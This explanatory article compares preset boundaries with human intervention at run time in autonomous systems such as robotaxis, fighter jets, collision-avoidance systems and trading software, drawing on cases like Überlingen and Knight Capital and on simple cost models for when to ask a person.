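# Human intervention at run time versus preset boundaries in autonomous systems under high uncertainty

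## What is the difference between setting boundaries and deciding at run time?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step, such as a robotaxi, an autopilot, a trading program or a software agent. People control such systems in two ways. They can set boundaries, which are limits set before operation on what the system may do, where, or under which conditions. They can also intervene at run time, which means deciding a particular case while the system is running, early enough to change the outcome. Engineers have worked on how to divide control between the two since at least the 1970s, in undersea vehicles, power plants and aircraft, and the same question now applies to robotaxis on public streets.

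Suppose a robotaxi reaches a crossing where the traffic lights have lost power. The company that runs the car could have set a boundary that forbids it to enter any district without electricity. The company could instead give a person watching through the cameras a veto, so that the car crosses by its own rules unless that person stops it or changes what it does. Or it could use an approval gate, which makes the car wait at the line until a person confirms that the way is clear. The boundary keeps the car out of streets it would have crossed safely, the veto fails if the person is looking elsewhere, and the approval gate leaves the car waiting if nobody answers.

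Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, combines preset boundaries with human intervention at run time. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but that a car may also send a remote worker a request to confirm its choice.

### Gate, veto and boundary

Engineers and lawyers usually speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", and they use the phrases loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish them causally, by asking whether the process would still produce a decision if the person contributed nothing. If it would not, the person is in the loop and acts as a gate, a contribution Baum and Laux call constitutive. If it would, and the person can only prevent, modify or override the decision, the person is on the loop and holds a veto, which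 they call corrective.

Under this test, an official who must sign every order is a gate even if he signs without reading, because no order takes effect without the signature. An adviser whom the system only consults is not a gate. A watcher who sees a decision and lets it pass has made no causal difference to it, although Baum and Laux grant that watching still serves a purpose, since the watcher would have stopped a bad decision. When a veto-holder steps in, the outcome depends on that person just as it would at a gate, which is why the two roles look so alike at that moment. They differ in all other cases, because decisions can take effect without anyone's help under a veto but not under a gate.

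Corrective control also varies with when the person acts. In the synchronous mode, a person follows operations live and can step in at once. In the asynchronous mode, a person reads the logs each day or week and adjusts the settings or orders retraining, which improves later cases but not those already logged. In the anticipatory mode, a person sets constraints before the system operates and does not watch it run. Synchronous control can include a delay, as long as the person can still step in before the decision takes effect. For example, if a bank sends out its automated loan decisions at six o'clock and an employee can pull any of them before then, her control is synchronous. (If the batch could not go out without her approval, she would be a gate.) Reading logs is not run-time intervention, because it happens too late to change the cases in them.

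Setting boundaries belongs to the anticipatory mode, but Baum and Laux count a preset limit as human involvement in a running system only if it concerns a particular deployment and someone can inspect the system's behaviour and revise the limit in response. They treat a limit that nobody can revisit during the system's life as ordinary design. A map of permitted streets that an operator can redraw within the hour could therefore count, while a speed limit built into a car's motor would not, even if both stay fixed during a given trip. The anticipatory mode may matter most for AI agents, whose actions can be too fast and too numerous for live correction.

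The same person can hold several of these positions in one vehicle. In an example from Baum and Laux, a car needs a person's confirmation to change lanes, so the person is a gate for lane changes. The car chooses its own route around traffic unless the person overrides it, so the person has a veto over routing. It also brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react, so a veto would be useless in practice, but a person who can adjust the sensitivity or trigger distance beforehand still sets a boundary on the braking. "Human in the loop" is therefore a poor label for a whole vehicle, because the person's role can differ from one decision to the next.

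German legislators wrote a comparable mixture into the Road Traffic Act. The text published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, the federal justice ministry, limits an autonomous vehicle to a defined operating area on public roads, which is a boundary. It also requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the vehicle during operation (a veto) and release driving manoeuvres for it (a gate). The release becomes relevant when the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example if a lorry had broken down beside a solid white line. Under the provision quoted in Fischer's (2025) slides for the German Aerospace Center, the vehicle must then be able to put itself into a minimal-risk state and propose possible manoeuvres to the supervisor.

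Waymo's arrangement is harder to classify. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its remote workers do not continuously monitor any vehicle, so nobody is standing by with a veto. They answer requests from the car's software, which can use or reject the answer. In *Fleet response* (2024), Waymo says the car keeps using its own sensor information while it waits, and in the vast majority of such situations finds its way without assistance. On that description, the advice looks like a weak form of correction rather than a gate. But after a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo acknowledged that slow responses to confirmation requests had added to congestion. That could hardly have happened unless some cars stood still at crossings until a person answered, and for those cars the confirmation worked as a gate.

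All of this is remote assistance, in which a person advises a vehicle that continues to drive itself. In remote driving, the person takes over the driving instead of approving or correcting what the machine does. Tesla told Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven autonomous-vehicle companies about their remote staff, that its workers can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

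Baum and Laux treat how a person reaches a judgement as a separate dimension from the person's causal position. In complementary intelligence, as they call it, the person could have reached the same judgement by independent means. In hybrid intelligence, the judgement depends on the machine's own representation of the scene, as when a surgeon sees tissue boundaries only through a digital overlay. The difference is one of degree. A Waymo remote worker can draw on both kinds of information, using live feeds from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional graphic of what the car detects around it. If the car's sensors have missed a traffic cone, the graphic will presumably lack the cone as well, and a worker who relies on it will confirm the car's mistake. The camera feed allows the worker to check the scene independently.

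### The supervisor's cycle

The older engineering literature describes the same division in terms of a person's job. In supervisory control, a person plans, instructs, monitors and corrects an automated system instead of operating the process by hand. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, explain that the term is based on an analogy with managing staff, in which a manager gives general directives and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Their simplest example is a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and vetoes the automatic closing of the doors by pressing a button to reopen them.

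Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided the supervisor's work into five functions. The supervisor plans what the computer should control and when to shut it down, then instructs, or teaches, the computer by programming the plan into it. During automatic operation, the supervisor monitors the system and makes small adjustments to its settings, and intervenes when necessary by interrupting the automatic control to stop a task, start another or handle an emergency by hand. Finally, the supervisor learns from what happened in order to plan better. Sheridan and Hennessy describe these functions as feeding back into one another at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting form a quick inner loop, an intervention leads to new instructions after a longer delay, and lessons from experience take the longest to affect the plans.

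In Sheridan's scheme, setting boundaries is part of planning and teaching, while exercising a veto is part of monitoring and intervening. Approval gates don't fit the scheme well, because Sheridan's computer runs until someone intervenes, while a gated one stops and waits. They most closely resemble teaching with one instruction for each action. The scheme has no single standard version. A later list in Sheridan's own text, hosted by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), has six functions, with diagnosing problems as a separate step between monitoring and intervening. This addition is sensible because a supervisor can see that something is wrong long before knowing what it is.

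Learning connects the two methods of control. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo began to give its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". The company had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early deployment, and it was now moving part of the decision to cross from the remote worker at run time into the car's preset rules. An operator can also move decisions the other way. If a rule turns out to produce bad results in some situation, the operator can withdraw it there and have the car escalate those cases to a person.

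### Where approval turns into veto

Many engineers describe the division of work between person and computer with a scale of ten levels of automation. The scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their manipulators. The levels of driving automation that carmakers cite belong to a different scale. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published the version now in common use in 2000. The table below adds a right-hand column to their scale that applies the causal test to each level.

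| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | No action follows |
| 2–4 | Offers a full set of options, a short list, or one suggestion | No action follows |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once the person approves | No action follows |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7–9 | Acts, then informs the person always (7), on request (8), or only when its program calls for it (9) | The action goes ahead |
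| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person | The action goes ahead |

The step from level 5 to level 6 is one of nine on the scale, but Baum and Laux argue that it differs in kind from the others because the person goes from having to approve an action to being able to veto it. The right-hand column supports their argument. The screens at the two levels might look identical, with the same proposal and the same two buttons, but if the person doesn't respond, the system does nothing at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6.

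We can therefore classify a real system by what its software does when no one answers. A car that asks for confirmation and drives on after thirty seconds without a reply is at level 6, even if the button is labelled "approve". If the veto window is shorter than the time a person needs to understand the situation, a nominally level 6 system is effectively at level 7. A veto over emergency braking has this problem.

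Another weakness of the scale is that it gives the whole system a single rating, from full human control to none, although a robotaxi may perceive its surroundings without help and still need permission for one manoeuvre. The 2000 version partly addressed this by rating four stages separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Sheridan remarked in the same year, with some concern, that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than anyone expected. The levels are still a convenient way to describe a single decision, but they describe a whole system poorly.

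### Three kinds of uncertainty

How much people can decide in advance depends on what they do not know about the environment. "High uncertainty" can mean any of three conditions, and preset limits work much better in some than in others.

Sometimes people know both the possible events and their probabilities, and aviation comes close to this. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) gives the reliability requirement for civil aircraft electronics as a catastrophic fault rate on the order of 10⁻⁹, which engineers usually count per flight hour. If a failure has probability p and would cause a loss of C, the expected loss is p × C, and a designer can compare that with the cost of a safeguard before the aircraft takes off. A person deciding at run time can improve on this calculation only if they know something about the particular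 case that the average leaves out.

However, a table can include a number for a probability even when nobody knows the actual chances. Hobbs and Li reproduce a NASA scale whose lowest category, "not likely", covers every probability from zero to 20 percent, so a one-in-ten event and a one-in-a-billion event would both fall into it. People can use a scale like this to sort their judgements, and often that is the best they can do.

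In other situations people can list the possibilities but have no basis for assigning chances. Economists since Frank Knight, who drew the distinction in 1921, have often called this condition "uncertainty" and kept the word "risk" for known chances. In one example from Waymo, a car comes to a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern, and it asks a remote worker which lane they close. The possible answers are few and obvious, but no record exists of how often this pattern on this kind of street has meant the left lane and how often the right, so p × C has no value for p. A preset rule can only guard against the worst possibility, for example by stopping short of both lanes, which is safe but slow. A person who looks at the site can often tell which lane is closed.

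People who write rules in advance cannot name events they did not think of. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported on a probable example, in which a robotaxi became part of the confusion around a shooting. Waymo's engineers may well have thought about gunfire in general, but they are much less likely to have worked out what a driverless car should do in that street, among those people, at that moment.

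A boundary can still cover such an event if it specifies the acceptable result and leaves the cause open. Sheridan and Hennessy argue that engineers cannot plan control actions in detail for rare and unfamiliar situations, but can define which system states are permissible and treat any departure from them as something to correct. "Leave room for ambulances", for example, applies whatever the reason an ambulance comes. The rule does not specify how to make room in a street full of fleeing people, and a person may be better at working that out. The same report, from 1984, recorded a belief of the time that human supervisors were far better than any computer-based optimal controller in nonroutine circumstances, partly because nobody could quantify the criteria for such circumstances. This was an opinion among engineers about the computers of their day, so it is weak evidence of relative performance.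 The difficulty of quantifying the criteria is more relevant today, since a faster computer does not settle what counts as a good outcome at the scene of a shooting.

Human judgement helps only if a person learns of the case, though. Waymo's workers respond to requests from the car, so they may never see an event that the software does not register as a problem. According to Axios, the shooting showed a limit of remote supervision at the very moments when a vehicle or the public needs urgent intervention.

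Cases also move between the three conditions. After an event surprises everybody, it becomes a known possibility with an unknown probability. If it recurs often enough, the operator can eventually estimate its frequency from records. An operator therefore has more reason to rely on human decisions at run time when its fleet is new to a city than five years later, provided that the city stays much the same.

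### Which decisions go where

Real systems combine preset boundaries with human judgement, so designers usually choose between them for each decision rather than for the whole system. The choice depends partly on time. Hobbs and Li recommend human approval for discrete actions with long intervals between them, such as planning a trajectory. They recommend letting the system act independently under human supervision where a human decision may come too late or where not every action needs approval. They recommend full independence, perhaps after some initial guidance, where regular communication with an operator is impossible. A robotaxi faces all these conditions in a single trip. It has minutes to choose a route, seconds to respond to an unlit traffic light and a fraction of a second to brake for a child, and it may lose its data connection in a tunnel.

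In the nuclear power plants that Sheridan and Hennessy describe, electronics follow preset rules to trigger the main safeguards, such as inserting boron rods and injecting high-pressure coolant, when an abnormality is extreme. The human supervisor takes the follow-up actions and handles less threatening failures entirely. This is probably because an extreme abnormality leaves little time and calls for much the same first response whatever caused it, so engineers can write the response down years ahead. Lesser faults differ more from one another, and they usually leave the operator time to find out which one has occurred.

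## How do preset boundaries work, and what do they miss?

Reactor safeguards are boundaries on measured quantities, such as pressure and temperature. Designers also set boundaries on the conditions in which a machine may run, the commands it may carry out and the places it may enter. These limits are easy to write and check, but most ignore momentum. Run-time assurance, a more elaborate kind of boundary, takes momentum into account.

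### Limits on conditions, commands and places

An operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, for which a company designs a system. A robotaxi's domain might cover city streets in rain or darkness but exclude snow and motorways. The domain works as a boundary only if a person or the car's software detects that the car is about to leave it. When forecasters expect snow, the operator can keep the fleet in the depot. If snow starts without warning, a car already carrying a passenger in traffic needs a fallback, such as pulling over, that works in weather outside its domain.

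A hard limit on actions restricts commands regardless of the surroundings. Tesla, for example, caps remote driving at 10 miles per hour. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a common way to enforce such limits, called hard clamping. Software replaces any command outside the permitted range with the nearest permitted value, so if the range is −1 to 1 and the controller asks for 1.7, the motor receives 1. The limit holds however badly the controller behaves, but it does not adjust to the situation. Ten miles per hour is much too fast when a child is one metre ahead, though it is slow for an empty street.

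A geofence is a boundary on location. Software compares the machine's position with a map and stops the machine or turns it back at the boundary. A drone flying at 20 metres per second that can slow by 5 metres per second every second needs 40 metres to stop, so a geofence that reacts only at the boundary lets the drone travel 40 metres past it. In January 2025 DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, replaced its built-in no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, which returned the decision to a person at run time.

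### The Simplex architecture

Run-time assurance sets limits that account for the distance a machine needs to stop. Software between the controller and the machine replaces any command that would make a safe recovery impossible. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in 2001. It pairs a controller too complex to verify, such as a neural network, with a simple one that engineers can verify. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as a working example. The plane's complex main controller flies it, while a second controller based on the older 747 keeps it within the limits of that simpler design.

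Suppose a car is driving towards a wall. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety constraint, which here means that the car has not hit the wall. A state is recoverable if the simple controller can keep the car from hitting the wall from then on. A car at speed v and distance d, with maximum braking a, can still stop if v² ≤ 2ad. If it can slow by 5 metres per second each second, a car at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres. At 39 metres its state is admissible but not recoverable, because no controller can prevent the crash.

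The system repeats the same cycle, say ten times a second:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command, such as holding the present speed.
2. The monitor reads the car's position and speed and predicts its state at the end of the cycle under that command.
3. The switching condition tests whether the predicted state is recoverable. If it is, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If it is not, the simple controller takes over and brakes.

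When the car is 43 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second, it would be 41 metres away after one more cycle, so the command goes through. At 41 metres, another cycle would bring it to 39 metres, so the simple controller brakes and the car stops one metre from the wall.

If a car starts in a recoverable state, Simplex guarantees that it will always remain in one. Simplex lets the untrusted controller's commands through only when they lead to another recoverable state. Otherwise the simple controller acts, and it can keep the car safe because a recoverable state is defined as one from which it can do so. The proof doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller works, so a company can retrain a neural network controller every week without repeating the safety verification, as long as the rest of the system stays the same.

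Engineers can calculate in advance the states from which a car approaching a wall can still recover, but they can rarely do this for an aircraft flying among mountains. For the aircraft, the monitor simulates the recovery manoeuvre during operation and checks that it ends somewhere safe, such as a holding circle. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that such run-time checks can replace advance verification of the backup controller. If the backup's newest plan fails the check, the system can follow the last plan that passed. In the paper's case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

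All these proofs concern a model of the machine. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of such systems, notes that a guarantee carries over to the real world only where its assumptions hold. For the car, the monitor must measure speed and distance correctly, and the brakes must work as well as the model predicts. If a wet road halves the braking, the car needs 80 metres to stop. It still begins to brake at 41, because the monitor has no information about the water, and it hits the wall at about 14 metres per second. Designers can assume the weaker braking from the start, but then the car brakes too early whenever the road is dry. They can also estimate a threshold from tests, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that this provides useful evidence, not a formal guarantee.

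The safety software must also run correctly. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so the protection is lost if the computer running the monitor crashes. Adding an identical monitor is a weak defence against programming errors, because both copies contain the same ones. According to *GURU* (2026), such shared errors are the main concern about common-cause failures in digital nuclear controls, and the established defence is to build the copies to different designs.

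### Ground-collision avoidance in fighters

The untrusted controller can also be a human. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount how his instructor, watching from another aircraft, called on him three times to recover. The order was correct, but the unconscious pilot could not carry it out. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

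Auto GCAS is a form of Simplex with one recovery manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls to wings level and then pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The software keeps predicting the path of that manoeuvre and starts it when the path, plus a buffer, would touch the terrain on a stored map. To set the timing, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that a recovery is not a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. They reasoned that an alert pilot would already have acted by then, so the boundary takes almost no control away from a pilot who is paying attention.

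The US Air Force began using the system on F-16s in 2014, and by the early 2020s credited it with saving more than ten pilots. That count leaves out dives in which the system failed or the pilot had switched it off, so it does not give a success rate. Even so, it is hard to see what a person could have done instead in the 2016 case.

### The Überlingen collision

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft and issues each crew a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend. When two equipped aircraft meet, the system coordinates their advisories, instructing one crew to climb and the other to descend. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were approaching each other at the same height near the German town of Überlingen. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident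 investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute before they collided.

Forty-three seconds before the collision, the air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's to descend. The Boeing's pilot followed the advice. A copilot on the Tupolev pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction and told the crew to look for the other aircraft on their right, although it was coming from the left. Both aircraft descended until they collided, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

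The controller had no display of the TCAS advisories. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio 23 seconds after TCAS had advised it, but the controller missed the message, partly because other transmissions overlapped with it. He therefore had less information than the TCAS equipment in either cockpit used. His instruction might have separated the aircraft if the Boeing had stayed level, and the TCAS advisories would have separated them if both crews had obeyed. But one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, which put both aircraft on the same path.

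ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, had already issued training objectives in 1997 under which a pilot who received conflicting instructions should follow the advisory. But the BFU found the wider body of rules and manuals incomplete and partly contradictory, and in October 2002 it recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS advisories. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, now in force in Britain, requires pilots to follow an advisory at once, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. ICAO's procedures also forbid controllers to change the flight path of an aircraft whose pilot has reported an advisory, until the pilot reports returning to the controller's instructions.

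Under this rule a preset procedure outranks the person on the ground, but people still have to carry it out. If a crew ignores an ordinary TCAS advisory, the aircraft continues on its course. *What's Going On Up There?*, by Stanislaw Drozdowski and Mateusz Michalski of EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation, used radar records covering nine million flight hours. It reports that crews followed only 38 percent of advisories, and flew 58 percent in the opposite direction or not at all. Compliance was markedly better twelve seconds after the advisory, but crews were still not flying almost a third of them correctly. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA, reports that 34 percent of advisories led to a manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Radar shows what an aircraft did but not why, and some of these crews may have had the other aircraft in sight.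 EASA, the European regulator, has warned crews against disregarding an advisory because of what they see from the cockpit. Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot fly the manoeuvre, which brings TCAS closer to Auto GCAS.

### Knight Capital and market circuit breakers

In 2012 the American broker Knight Capital had no automatic limit that could have stopped a runaway trading program. Most of what is publicly known about the incident comes from *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), issued by the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The order was part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

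Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. On that server, a setting meant for the new software activated old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The code no longer counted the shares already bought or sold, so it kept sending orders after the customer's order was complete. On the morning of 1 August, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. These left Knight with unintended holdings of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions.

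Knight had limits, but they were in the wrong places or had no effect on trading. It had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. A price cap did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. The account that accumulated the unwanted shares had a position limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. At their average rate of growth, the positions would have passed that limit in about one second.

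Instead, Knight relied on people to watch a screen that had no alarm, did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the old code, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the positions growing, but the router stayed connected to the market while technicians looked for the cause. The technicians then removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code there too and increased the losses. Staff could have stopped the orders by disconnecting the router, even without understanding the fault, but Knight had no procedure for when to do so. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case.

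Exchanges set boundaries of this kind for whole markets with circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices have moved by a preset amount. In the United States, a fall of 7 percent in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close halts trading in all shares for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent halts it again, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The two shorter halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. The rule applies whether or not the fall is justified, and a halt gives brokers time to look for faulty orders and fund managers time to decide whether the new prices are worth paying. The 7 percent threshold stopped trading on four days in March 2020.

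How much a pause helps people depends on its length. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in one share-index future for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. Trading programs can recalculate in five seconds, but a person hardly has time to call a colleague.

### What boundaries miss

Auto GCAS guards against an outcome, hitting the ground, so it recovers an aircraft whether the pilot has fainted or misread the altimeter. But designers must still anticipate the outcome. Auto GCAS's terrain map doesn't include other aircraft, so engineers built a separate system to prevent mid-air collisions. Companies often add a boundary only after something has gone wrong, and then draw it too narrowly. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight limited the system's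 operating hours and added a check for test data. The SEC criticised the company for preventing only the problem that had occurred, without considering whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

A limit also fails if the machine does not measure the condition that matters. The car in the earlier example did not measure how wet the road was. At Knight, one part of the order system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. A faulty navigation unit could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground, so its designers made it stop intervening when a supporting part fails. This is sensible, but it leaves the pilot without the protection. Software can estimate its own uncertainty and hand over control when that uncertainty is high. *GURU* warns that these estimates become less reliable when conditions differ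 from the training data, which is when the machine most needs them.

Limits can conflict even when each is reasonable. Hobbs and colleagues describe an unmanned aircraft about to hit the ground and cross a geofence at the same time. If separate monitors handle the two dangers, the software may avoid the ground first and cross the fence while doing so. A single integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but it costs much more to build. If no such manoeuvre exists, someone must have ranked the limits in advance, and the right ranking depends on whether an empty field or a busy runway lies beyond the fence.

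Harm can also build up from steps that are each within the rules. Every order that Knight's router sent was an ordinary order to buy or sell a listed share, and the damage came from their number. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar problem in cars. Most run-time checks judge whether the next manoeuvre is safe, and a car can pass every one while using up the time or energy it needs to reach its destination. The framework also tests whether each high-level command leaves the rest of the trip possible. In the San Francisco power cut, the harm built up across a fleet. One robotaxi waiting at a dark crossing for confirmation did little harm, but many waiting at once added to the congestion.

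### Would tighter limits solve this?

Stricter limits could have reduced the damage in Knight's case, but they needed to cover a different quantity from the firm's existing price cap. A cap on the firm's total position, linked to the router, would have stopped most of the damage and would rarely have interfered with normal business. Tightening the price cap would have achieved nothing, because it did not apply to the orders in question.

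Tightening an existing limit usually produces more false alarms. Suppose a robotaxi meets a danger once in 100,000 trips that only an emergency stop can avert, and its monitor stops it needlessly once in 1,000 trips. It then makes about 100 needless stops for every useful one. A stricter threshold that doubled the needless stops would add another 100 per 100,000 trips and would catch, at most, the few dangers that the old threshold missed.

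False alarms also affect whether people keep using a system. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off, losing all its protection. So the designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with a lift, whose doors can reopen needlessly many times a day because a delay has little effect on passengers. How tight a limit should be therefore depends on the consequences of a needless intervention as well as on the danger it guards against.

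In January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced a tighter circuit breaker than the American one. A fall of 5 percent paused trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7 percent closed the market for the day. The rule closed the market on two of its first four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading. The regulator then suspended the rule. Many observers thought traders had rushed to sell because they feared the next halt would trap them. Other worries were pushing prices down that week, so nobody can say how much of the fall the rule caused.

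Engineers can make some interventions less disruptive. Simplex switches abruptly from one controller to the other, which in a car might mean full braking. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative, active set invariance filtering, which selects the safe command closest to the one the controller proposed, so the car might only slow down a little. This works for quantities that can change by degrees, such as speed and steering. But a robotaxi at a dark crossing has to either go or wait, and a car that waits in a traffic lane may be safe in the monitor's model even while it blocks an ambulance. The operator then has to weigh the drawbacks of waiting against those of asking a person.

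## When is a human decision at run time worth its cost?

Asking a person is worthwhile when the answer lowers the expected loss by more than the cost of the labour and the delay. A robotaxi that hesitates at a dark crossing can ask a person, act on its own judgement, or stop, for example by pulling over and giving up the trip.

### Act, ask or stop

Let L be the loss from a wrong decision, e the machine's error rate in cases like this one, and h the person's error rate. Asking the person adds a labour cost c and a loss w from waiting, which includes the delay to traffic behind the car. Stopping causes a loss S, which includes the lost trip and any danger from the parked car. The expected loss is then eL if the machine acts, hL + c + w if it asks, and S if it stops.

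In an invented example, a wrong decision costs $10,000, and the car errs in 4 percent of such cases while a person errs in 1 percent. Asking the person costs $1 in labour and $5 in waiting, and stopping costs $150. The expected cost is then $400 if the car acts alone and $100 + $1 + $5 = $106 if it asks, so it should ask.

Suppose a power cut hits half the city and dozens of cars send questions to the same worker. The worker hurries, so the human error rate rises to 3 percent, and the cars wait longer, so waiting costs 60. Asking then costs 300 + 1 + 60 = 361, and the car should stop instead. Either change alone would also make stopping the better choice, because asking would cost 161 if the answers were slow but careful and 306 if they were quick but hurried.

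Asking is better than acting whenever (e − h)L is greater than c + w. The person therefore has to be less likely to err than the machine, and high uncertainty does not guarantee that. Fog at the crossing makes the car more likely to err, but it also degrades the camera feed that the remote worker relies on. If e and h both rise to 20 percent, asking adds c + w without reducing the expected loss from errors.

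With the normal figures, asking is the cheapest option when the loss from a wrong decision, L, is between 200 and 14,400. Below 200, acting without asking is cheaper because the possible loss is too small to justify the question. Above 14,400, stopping is cheaper because even a 1 percent chance that the person decides wrongly is too costly. With the overloaded worker, asking is not the cheapest option at any value of L.

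*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a similar result for an AI agent that can check a stored memory before relying on it. Checking is worthwhile only within a limited range of stakes. Above that range, no confirmation from an imperfect check would justify going ahead. If the cost of checking is too high, it isn't worthwhile at any stakes. Even a perfect check avoids the cost of stopping only when going ahead is safe, so with a 4 percent chance of danger and a stopping cost of 150, it is worth at most 0.96 × 150 = 144.

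If a car can stop with little harm, the calculation favours stopping in the gravest cases, although people tend to assume that these are the decisions to refer to a human. If stopping is itself dangerous, as it is on a railway crossing, even a hurried human answer may be the best option, provided that it comes early enough for the car to move before the train arrives.

So far, the person's decision has replaced the machine's. With an approval gate, the car crosses only if both the software and the person judge it safe. Suppose 4 percent of the software's proposals to cross are wrong, and the person misjudges 1 percent of proposals, independently of the software. An unsafe crossing then happens in 0.04 percent of cases, at an expected cost of 4. The person's refusals stop the car in about 5 percent of cases, which adds 7, and asking the person adds 6. The total is about 17, far below 106.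 But if the person overlooks a quarter of the software's mistakes, the total rises to about 112. The value of a gate depends mainly on how often reviewers catch the machine's errors.

Near the break-even point, a small change in ability reverses the best policy. With the normal figures, a car with an error rate of 1.1 percent should ask and one with a rate of 1.0 percent should act, so a minor software update could eliminate thousands of requests. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds such jumps in a model of workers who hand tasks to AI and choose how thoroughly to check the results. Still, an operator with only a rough estimate of e loses little by choosing wrongly near the break-even point, because the two options are almost equally good there.

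In the same model, delegation can benefit the worker while harming the institution. Robotaxis create a similar conflict, because the company pays the remote worker while other road users bear much of the waiting. When answers are accurate but slow, asking costs 161 in total and stopping costs 150. If the company bears the full cost of stopping but only 10 of the 60 for waiting, asking costs it 111, so it will let its cars wait in the road.

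### Writing a rule or deciding the case

An operator can also put effort into a better rule once and then use it at every crossing. Lawmakers face a similar choice. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules, whose content lawmakers fix before people act, with standards, which get their content only afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, while a ban on driving "too fast for the conditions" is a standard, because a court has to work out what it required on the day. Rules typically take more effort to create but less to interpret and apply. Deciding in advance is therefore worthwhile when the effort of writing the rule is spread over many similar cases. When cases are rare and varied, it is better to decide later, since nobody then spends effort on questions that never come up.

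Suppose engineers can write and test a rule for dark crossings for $50,000. If the rule cuts the car's error rate from 4 percent to 0.8 percent, acting costs $80 per crossing, compared with $106 for asking, and the rule pays for itself after about 1,900 crossings. If the crossings differ so much that the rule cuts the error rate only to 2 percent, acting costs $200, more than asking, so the rule never pays for itself. Shootings in the street are poorly suited to a rule because they are rare and differ greatly from one another.

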